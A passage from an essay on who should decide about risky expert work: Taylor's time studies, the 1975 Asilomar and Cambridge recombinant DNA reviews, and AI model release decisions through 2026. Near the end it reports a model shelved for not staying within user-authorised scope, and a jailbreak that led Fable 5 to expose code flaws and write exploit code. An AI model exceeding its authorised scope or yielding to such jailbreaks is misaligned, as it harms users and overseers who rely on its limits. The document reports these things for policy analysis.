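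In *Frederick W. Taylor's 1899 pig iron observations*, Wrege and Hodgetts (2000) returned to the primary sources and again concluded that the pig-iron story was wrong. Some of the added details may not have been Taylor's. According to a *Letter to the Editor* about the book's origins, his associate Morris Cooke assembled much of the material and embellished the story as a reporter might.

Noll loaded far more iron than before, and his pay rose. A few years later he lost his house and his job because of drinking, though nobody knows whether the work contributed. Taylor later wanted proof that the work had not ruined Noll. ExplorePAHistory reports that an associate found Noll driving a team of horses and got an obliging doctor to pronounce him healthy, for which Taylor paid $50.

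### Watertown

The army was more receptive to Taylor than the navy was. A Swedish essay, *Den första strejken och dess följdverkningar* (2020), notes that army officers had already tried his ideas in their workshops with little resistance. General William Crozier, who ran the army's arsenals, brought in Taylor's associates to reorganise the one at Watertown, Massachusetts. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money (2014), Taylor warned the officers there to prepare the workers before timing them, but the officers wanted quick results.

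In August 1911 a moulder in the foundry refused to let Dwight Merrick, one of Taylor's men, time him. The arsenal fired him, and the other moulders walked out. In a letter to the commanding officer, they called the stopwatch humiliating and "un-American in principle". They returned after about a week, but unions had already been urging their members to write to Congress. Aitken, in *Scientific Management in Action*, a history of the dispute, thinks Taylor's followers were naive about the emotional side of work. The moulders' letter supports him. They objected to being watched and timed, so a more accurate stopwatch would not have satisfied them.

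The House of Representatives appointed a three-member committee to investigate, chaired by William B. Wilson, a former coal miner and union official. Taylor testified for several days in January 1912. He said his system required a "mental revolution", in which workers and employers would stop fighting over how to divide the surplus and cooperate to increase it. Wilson asked what would happen to workers who were not first-class. Taylor replied that every man willing to work could be first-class at something, as a dray horse is at pulling coal, but that he had no place for a man who could work and wouldn't, whom he compared to a bird that can sing and won't. Wilson told him the committee was dealing with men, for whose benefit society exists, and not with horses or singing birds. The committee did not recommend a law.

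Two years later, Taylor appeared before the Commission on Industrial Relations, which Congress had created after a bomb killed 21 people at the *Los Angeles Times* during a labour dispute. Taylor told one commissioner that workers had no voice in setting their bonus. He also conceded to the commission's lawyer, William Thompson, that the owner chose the system and that the worker could not choose the investigator. When Thompson asked who would decide if a worker and an owner disagreed about a time study, Taylor said that he would not decide it himself: "This code of laws decides it". Thompson replied that a code of laws is inanimate and cannot decide anything.

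Taylor had also claimed that nobody working under his system had ever struck. The commission's investigators found several strikes at plants that used it. When a commissioner raised one such case, Taylor replied that the plant had not fully adopted the system. That may have been true, but if a strike is enough to show that a plant has not fully adopted the system, no strike could disprove his claim.

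### Hoxie's study and the stopwatch ban

The commission asked Robert Hoxie, an economist at the University of Chicago, to find out how scientific management worked in practice. He worked with Robert Valentine, a consultant who represented employers' views, and John Frey, who edited the moulders' union journal. They listed the claims Taylor and his rivals made for their systems and the unions' allegations against them, then visited thirty-five workplaces in early 1915 to check both. Hoxie published the results that year as *Scientific Management and Labor*.

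Hoxie and his colleagues visited no workplace that followed Taylor's system in full. Many firms had adopted time studies and bonuses but skipped the slower work of improving machines and training supervisors. Hoxie listed more than a dozen points at which a time study depended on someone's judgement, such as which worker to time, how many readings to take, and how much time to add for fatigue and delay. Two honest observers could therefore set quite different tasks for the same job. The people who did the timing were often poorly paid and knew little about the trade. Hoxie also found no scientific method for setting the basic wage to which firms added the bonus.

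Hoxie accepted that Taylor's system could raise output a great deal. Valentine and Frey endorsed his main conclusions. Taylor's followers complained that the visits had been too short, and thirty-five workplaces could not represent all of American industry. But the sample should have favoured Taylor if anything, since it included plants that leading advocates of scientific management considered good examples.

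In March 1915, before Hoxie had reported, Congress attached a condition to the army's funding that barred managers from using the money to time employees with a stopwatch or pay them bonuses. Congress renewed such bans, with some changes, until 1949. They applied only to government workplaces, so private employers could keep using stopwatches and bonuses.

### What Taylor did know

Taylor's strongest evidence came from cutting metal. Over 26 years, he and his colleagues recorded at least 30,000 experiments and turned 800,000 pounds of steel and iron into chips. They found that the best cutting speed depended on twelve variables, including the hardness of the metal and the shape of the tool. They also helped develop tools of a new "high-speed" steel that could cut up to seven times as fast as older ones. When the superintendent of one machine shop called his claims boasting, Taylor let him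 choose a typical machine. Both sides timed its experienced operator on each part. After Taylor's team changed the pulleys, tools and speeds, the machine finished similar parts between two and a half and nine times as fast, so the superintendent could see that Taylor was right without following the mathematics.

Other gains are harder to check. Taylor reports that labourers in the Bethlehem yard went from moving 16 tons each a day to 59. He credits part of the increase to buying different shovels for ore and coal, after finding that a man shovels most with about 21 pounds on the shovel. He says the cost fell from 7.2 cents a ton to 3.3, including the wages of every foreman and clerk. But the labourers' pay of $1.88 a day comes to 3.2 cents a ton, which leaves around $9 a day for everyone who supervised the 140 men. That seems too little. Snow thinks Taylor's clients gained much more from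 his accounting methods and his rearrangement of their factories than from his control of workers.

Louis Brandeis, the lawyer who joined the Supreme Court in 1916, made the system famous. In November 1910 he represented businesses fighting an increase in railway freight rates, and argued that the railways could instead save a million dollars a day through "scientific management". He believed that higher output could pay for higher wages and shorter hours, and urged unions to support the system and bargain over its terms.

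Brandeis accepted much of Taylor's knowledge without accepting his claim to authority. Taylor's cutting speeds were useful even to someone who rejected everything he said about workers, whereas Carl Brigham's racial ranking was worthless once the test scores behind it had been discredited. Using the cutting speeds didn't require much obedience either. Barth built a slide rule that let a machinist with no mathematics find the right speed in less than half a minute. A firm could have handed out slide rules and left its machinists in charge of their lathes, but Taylor put a "speed boss" over them. He had a better argument for authority over bricklayers, who work side by side and cannot go faster than their neighbours, so someone has to coordinate any change of method. But this does not show that the employer alone should choose the coordinator.

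Taylor's own account gives a mixed answer to Raz's question of whether people do better by obeying. At a factory that made steel balls for bicycles, he let about 120 female inspectors vote on cutting their day from ten and a half hours to ten for the same pay, and they unanimously refused. Some months later he shortened the day anyway, in steps, to eight and a half hours, and output rose each time. In the end, 35 women did the work of 120, more accurately and for 80% to 100% more pay. If his account is accurate, those 35 were better off than if he had respected the vote. The others had been right to be wary of him, since they lost their jobs there. He says they included many of the most intelligent and hardest-working women.

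Workers could reasonably doubt a time study by an investigator their employer had hired, especially when so many of its steps depended on judgement. In *Efficiency by Consent* (1915), Brandeis argued that workers should help check whether conditions were fair and that their representatives had to take part in dividing the gains, because the division was a matter of judgement. Some employers and unions later tried this. In the men's clothing industry after the First World War, the Amalgamated Clothing Workers helped set production standards, and its members accepted time studies that they could challenge before an arbitrator.

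## Recombinant DNA: scientists' rules and a city's review, 1974–1977

In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, got a chance to challenge experts, as the clothing workers had, when they questioned biologists who wanted to experiment with genes in their city. These biologists had a better claim to authority than Taylor or the race scientists because they had warned about the risks of their own work, paused some of it, and drafted rules for the rest.

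### What biologists could do and what they feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from different organisms. By 1972 it had become easy to make. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at particular points and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A biologist can use it to join a gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copies the plasmid and its gene every time it divides. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how John Morrow, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer did this with frog DNA in 1973. Their success suggested that bacteria might one day manufacture human insulin.

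The usual host for recombinant DNA was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into it. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. If the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer genes. Nobody knew how likely this was, and some of the experiments that could have measured the risk were the ones scientists feared. Berg postponed the work.

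Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts an exchange at a meeting on tumour viruses that Berg organised in January 1973. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the work and would get none of the fame. The two men could have agreed on all the facts about viruses and still disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable.

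### The pause

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write rules, and called for an international meeting.

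The letter had no legal force, but it changed what people did. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, promised to stop plasmid experiments he was already doing and sent hundreds of scientists a 16-page memorandum on the dangers. The French government's research agency imposed a similar pause through its grants. Boyer and Cohen signed the letter, although it restricted work in their own field.

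### Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Roughly 90 were American, and the rest came from twelve other countries. Berg chose the final list. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and sixteen journalists, who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Nobody represented laboratory workers, environmental groups or the towns where the laboratories were.

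David Baltimore, a virologist on the organising committee, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of human beings and the use of the new methods in weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, thinks Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, would have helped the others understand the threat of such weapons had he been there. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The letter's signatories, who included bacterial geneticists at Harvard and MIT, argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter.

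Many participants also lacked some of the expertise they needed. They knew a great deal about genes, but judging whether an altered gut bacterium could start an epidemic required knowledge of infectious disease. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause such an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted to having too little experience. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to take much account of it. Kahneman and Klein's point that skill tends to be uneven applies to some of the best biologists in the world.

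The conference recommended matching precautions to the estimated danger. Biologists would need few precautions to join DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature. Work with random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds, which might contain hidden tumour viruses, would require a better-protected laboratory and a weakened host. The participants thought some experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous disease organisms, were too dangerous to do for the time being. The idea of a weakened host owed much to the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner, who urged his colleagues to design bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory.

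The evening before the vote, lawyers told the scientists about their liability if someone got hurt, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might get the final say over their research. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, thinks this made them more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight. Berg called for a show of hands just before lunch, and only four or five people opposed the statement. They included Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the pause to end without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen, who objected that he could not support a text whose final wording he had not seen. Anderson voted in favour but later explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than its large majority would normally be.

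### The federal guidelines

The next day, an NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines, issued on 23 June 1976, set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which required little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets. A P3 laboratory kept its air pressure low so that air flowed inward. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, from EK1, which allowed ordinary K-12, to EK3, which required a weakened strain that had passed tests in animals.

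At the middle level, EK2, no more than one in 100 million bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory still carrying the new DNA. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling one millilitre would leave around ten survivors, and spilling ten litres would leave around 100,000. Biologists needed both kinds of containment because a few bacteria of a weakened strain could still survive, and accidents could happen even in a good laboratory.

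The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. At a public hearing on the draft, Curtiss warned that people might think the scientists who wrote the rules had a personal interest in them, and suggested that the NIH consult a wider range of people. The published guidelines largely followed the experts' recommendations.

### Cambridge reviews the research

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, and some of its own biologists objected. A local newspaper put the dispute on its cover in June 1976. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called a public hearing for 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. According to a transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, he told the Harvard delegation to avoid abbreviations because most people in the room were laypeople.

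After a second hearing on 7 July, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He decided against a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject and had not taken a side. He also decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral residents, because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He chose residents with no stake in the research, and none of them did research in biology. They included a nun who worked at a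 Catholic hospital, a former mayor with a business, a structural engineer, a nurse and social worker, an infectious disease physician, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University and later wrote a history of the controversy.

The board had no power to pass laws, but it could hire consultants, ask for reports from the biosafety committees at Harvard and MIT, and see the plans for P3 laboratories. Sullivan asked the universities to send the city's health commissioner those committees' minutes and to let him attend their meetings. Cambridge Day reports that the board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. The members set up one session like a trial, in which scientists from each side argued their case and questioned each other. The board could see which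 claims each side disputed and how well each expert answered, which is the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list. Goldman also warns about good debaters, and Cambridge Day's account suggests that the supporters had the more polished argument, as well as the existing data.

The board did not have to decide which scientists were right about the danger. It could also ask what would happen if the optimists were wrong, and what precautions would make that less harmful. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions:

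- P3 experiments had to use a host at the EK2 level or better, even where the NIH would have accepted ordinary K-12.
- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its staff.
- The biosafety committee at each institution had to include a technician and a community member with no ties to the institution.
- Laboratories had to test their bacteria for purity and for resistance to common antibiotics.
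- They had to try to find out whether the bacteria were surviving in the bodies of laboratory workers.
- A city biohazards committee would oversee all of this research in Cambridge.

The Crimson describes the resulting rules as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. But the ordinance turned grant conditions into law and applied to everyone doing recombinant DNA work in the city, including companies. The board also wrote that decisions about the risks and benefits of dangerous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

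Vellucci wanted another 90-day ban but had to settle for 30 days, Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually*. In February 1977 the whole council, including Vellucci, voted to pass nearly all of the board's recommendations. The National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* calls the ordinance the country's first law on recombinant DNA research. Erik Dahl's *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (1977) reports that by December three members of the old board were advising the new biohazards committee on how to do its job.

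### What happened to the risk estimates

The danger turned out to be much smaller than the participants at Asilomar had feared. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria concluded that K-12 had no serious prospect of becoming an epidemic organism. That year, biologists also discovered that most animal genes contain stretches of DNA that a cell must cut out of its working copy of the gene before making a protein. Bacteria lack the machinery for this, so they usually cannot use a natural animal gene.

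Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH led a more direct test, reported in 1979. The team put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice. None of the mice given bacteria with a single copy of the virus's DNA became infected with polyoma. Carlson and Goldhaber (1977), in *Recombinant DNA*, describe an overflow crowd at a December 1977 NIH meeting on relaxing the guidelines. The NIH began to relax the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

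None of this shows that the pause was a mistake. Fredrickson argues that a fair judgement of Asilomar has to leave out both the harms that never appeared and the benefits that did, since nobody could know about either in 1975. Rudner's reasoning also supports the pause, since an epidemic would have been much worse than a few years' delay. But the participants had some evidence at the time, from Anderson and others, that K-12 was fairly harmless. If more specialists in infectious disease had attended, the participants might have reached the Falmouth conclusion sooner.

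### Restraint or control of the agenda

Berg thought Asilomar had worked. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he wrote that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The scientists who knew most had accepted delays that the law did not require, and the government adopted their rules within a day. Berg also defended the narrow agenda on the grounds that the conference lasted less than four days, the safety question was urgent, and uses such as altering human genes were still speculative.

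Krimsky's history, *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), is much more critical. He objects to how the organisers chose participants, limited the discussion and handled dissent, and suggests that they could have asked health and environmental organisations to nominate people. He concedes that the scientists might then have lost control of the issues. Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut argue in "CRISPR Democracy" (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015) that this control was the problem. In their view, the scientists reduced the question to the risks they understood best, so everyone else had to defer to them. They quote Senator Edward Kennedy's complaint that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

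The strongest evidence for this view comes from the later fights over genetically modified crops, which included boycotts, lawsuits and trade disputes. Asilomar dealt with preventing accidental escapes and left aside what should happen when companies released altered organisms on purpose. Jasanoff and colleagues see the crop fights as the public reopening questions that Asilomar had closed. A four-day meeting that also took on farming, patents and eugenics might have produced no safety rules at all, but that doesn't explain why scientists should have set the agenda for the years that followed. Some of them tried to, including Cohen, who worked against legislation to control the research.

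Cohen also had a commercial connection that few people at Asilomar knew about. In November 1974, four months after he and Boyer signed the letter asking for a pause, Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Morrow wrote to Berg about it in January 1975, and Berg worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiments, asked Cohen about the patent at the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it. He maintained that he would gain nothing personally, and Stanford said it would use the patent to make companies follow the NIH rules. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

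Scientists found it harder to restrain themselves once they were competing. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. His laboratory kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, and eventually destroyed them. Yi cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory who found that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech lawfully avoided the guidelines by building its insulin gene from chemicals, since the rules mainly concerned natural DNA that might carry something unknown.

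### Asilomar as a model for AI

In February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence held a meeting on the long-term future of AI at Asilomar, choosing the site because of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, brought more than a hundred AI researchers, executives and scholars there. They produced 23 "Asilomar AI Principles", keeping only those that at least 90% of the participants supported. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The institute cited the principles in its March 2023 open letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

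The 1975 statement specified the precautions biologists should take for each type of experiment, and an agency that funded their work enforced it. The 2017 principles are much more general and are not binding. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but in a resolution without legal force. The biologists seem to have kept to their pause, but no developer stopped training because of the 2023 letter.

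Money explains part of the difference. In 1975 most of the people who could do the experiments worked at universities on public grants, and they could wait a few months without losing customers. AI developers have investors, products and competitors, so the biologists' behaviour in 1974 is a poor guide to what they will do, and the insulin race is a better one. Berg drew this lesson in his 2008 essay, advising scientists at publicly funded institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research.

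The comparison also fails on containment. A biologist who kept bacteria inside a P3 laboratory had largely solved the problem that Asilomar addressed. An AI developer trains a model for people to use, so releasing it is a deliberate act, closer to planting a modified crop than to accidentally spilling a culture.

In February 2025, fifty years after the conference, biologists, historians and others met at Asilomar again, and one of their themes was the use of AI in biotechnology. That October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The 1974 letter left scientists to decide when to end the pause, with no requirement for public support.

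### Asilomar, Cambridge and the seven tests

The Cambridge board did better than Asilomar on several tests, though not because its members knew more. It did better on the interest test because its members had nothing to gain from either decision, whereas the biologists at Asilomar were writing rules for their own laboratories, and some stood to gain from patents or feared for their field. On the contestability test, critics at Asilomar could hand out a letter, whereas in Cambridge residents could attend the hearings, opponents could question the experts, and voters could replace the councillors who passed the ordinance.

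The board also comes closer to passing Estlund's acceptability test. A resident who suspected biologists of caring too much about their own research could still accept a decision by neighbours who had no stake in that research and reported to an elected council. The board's result on the scope test is more mixed. It could weigh a risk on behalf of the people who would bear it, which the scientists' knowledge of biology did not qualify them to do. But Sullivan had asked it only about public health, and, much like Asilomar, it did not address the wider ethical questions.

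Neither group did well on the track-record test, because nobody had ever checked a forecast about recombinant bacteria against an outcome. Both also found the identification test hard. The board had to choose between distinguished scientists who disagreed, and the participants at Asilomar did not always notice which of their colleagues understood epidemics.

The scientists' rules do well on Raz's service test in one respect, because a biologist who knew little about gut bacteria would probably have been safer following the guidelines than trusting her own judgement. It is less clear that the board made Cambridge much safer, since it accepted most of what the NIH had already decided and the danger proved to be small. Its review delayed some experiments for seven months, but it let residents decide whether to accept the risk in Cambridge. An epidemic would have spread beyond the city, though,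 and people across the river in Boston had no vote.

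## Who decides whether an AI model is released, 2019–2026

No public funder like the NIH holds AI developers to guidelines, and until 2026 the federal government had never stopped a developer from releasing a model. The companies decided for themselves, and the public argument over whether they should began in 2019 with OpenAI's GPT-2, which wrote passable prose about half the time.

### GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model, the training code and the data because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk.

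OpenAI's evidence was a set of writing samples and a list of possible misuses. On familiar subjects, GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI reported no experiment on whether the text would fool anyone or save a spammer any work. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right and that other researchers could probably reproduce the model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the people who wrote the post.

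Many researchers were annoyed that OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, describes the reaction among academics who study language as largely negative. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) sets out a popular theory that OpenAI had withheld the model to get press coverage. MIT Technology Review found others who thought withholding it was a smart precaution.

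The digital-rights group EFF did not say whether withholding GPT-2 was correct, but it criticised how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI had published a list of risks without seriously assessing them, and had let a few journalists try the full model before academics could. It had also called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer-security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it. EFF pointed out that no company can issue a fix for people's readiness to believe fake news, so OpenAI could keep the model secret for as long as it liked. EFF also doubted that any single organisation could judge the effects of its own work objectively. Clark seemed to share this doubt, asking in a post reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* how anyone should assess such risks and "who does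 this?"

OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, in May, August and November, and let outside partners study them. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found the text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores out of ten as 6.07 for a version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for one with 774 million, and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the last increase, of only 0.19, as a reason to release the full model. Releasing in stages had the advantage that the smaller models gave evidence about the larger ones before anyone had to decide whether to release them.

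Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this rate too low to rely on by itself. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written ones, it would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones.

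By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics could say the danger had been imaginary, and OpenAI could say nine months of warning had helped. Neither claim can be proved, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. OpenAI knew how GPT-2 worked, but its decision depended mostly on what people would do with the model, which it did not know.

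### Written thresholds

Developers later tried to decide in advance how to handle dangerous models. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year. Each company lists abilities that might let a model do severe harm, such as by helping to make biological weapons, and its staff test for them. If a model has one of these abilities, or if staff cannot rule it out, the company has to put certain safeguards in place before release. At the most dangerous levels, it needs safeguards before continuing development.

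In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help. Someone has to interpret these words, for instance by deciding whether a model that breaks into two hardened systems out of ten has broken into "many".

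At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can review the decision. Anthropic gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the law lets each company choose its own thresholds. A company that broke its own rule could be fined, though it could also change the rule first.

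Anthropic made such a change in February 2026. Its policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that under the new version Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A respectable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops for six months and its rivals carry on, the dangerous models arrive at about the same time, from companies that took less care. But competitors are usually close, so the new version may not require a pause in most cases where one would matter. Anyone who had trusted Anthropic with these decisions because of its promise had no way to enforce it.

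### Mythos Preview, Astra and the model that stayed inside

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. According to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), it gave a version to selected companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, through a programme called Project Glasswing to help them improve their security. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that about fifty organisations had access, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defence.

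Anthropic had a much better case for secrecy than OpenAI did in 2019. The comparison with responsible disclosure works because a software maker can fix a flaw, and publishing the details first would help attackers. A company that received a report from Anthropic could confirm that the flaw was real. Everyone else had to wait for the fixes before they could check the flaws, and could not check the model's general ability at all without access to it.

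The choice of the fifty is harder to justify by expertise. Anthropic's engineers could tell which software had many security flaws, and perhaps which companies could use the model well. But a small hospital that ran the same software got no early help of its own and had to hope that its suppliers were on the list. Government agencies were also asking for access. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reports that the budget office told agencies it was looking into whether they could use Mythos, while the administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

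OpenAI handled Astra differently in September. It sold the model with safeguards and restricted only the advanced hacking functions to selected testers. The evidence for the Critical rating came from OpenAI. Outside customers could see whether the safeguards refused a request, but they could not repeat the tests behind the rating without the version OpenAI withheld.

Later that month OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it did so because the model did not reliably stay within the scope that its users had authorised. No customer gained access, so nobody outside the company could check the problem or how serious it was. The decision presumably cost OpenAI money, which makes the safety concern more believable than a warning attached to a product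 launch. The case also shows how much depends on the company, since the public learned about the tests from a newspaper.

### The White House objects

In late April Anthropic wanted to let about 70 more companies use Mythos, for a total of roughly 120, but the White House opposed this. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* cites an unnamed official and says the objections concerned both security and computing power. According to The Decoder, officials including David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Concern about capacity is a reason to ration access, and has little to do with whether the additional companies could be trusted.

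The administration published no order or legal reasoning, and seems to have relied on Anthropic's willingness to cooperate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #167*, called this the start of an era of "prior restraint", in which the government can veto a release before it happens, and thought it was probably illegal. He was also alarmed that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies prove a drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

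On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The agencies would also design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it, and work with the government to choose those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, says that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14.

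Under the order's own terms, its section on releases does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened prosecution. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it turned both models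 off for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is part of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown sees some basis for worrying about foreign spies, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using that regulation to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

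It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill that would give the department power over remote access. The department could reply that a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this reply weak. An engineer can also, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

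Even if the law did apply, it does not specify how serious a safety problem has to be. Commerce acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws.

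Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had left out. But Anthropic says every other model it tested, including much weaker ones and two from OpenAI, could write the same demonstration. If so, switching off Fable 5 did very little to limit attackers. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read the report because Anthropic showed it to her. She says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious jailbreak that could reveal previously unknown flaws. The public could not tell which description was right without reading the report.

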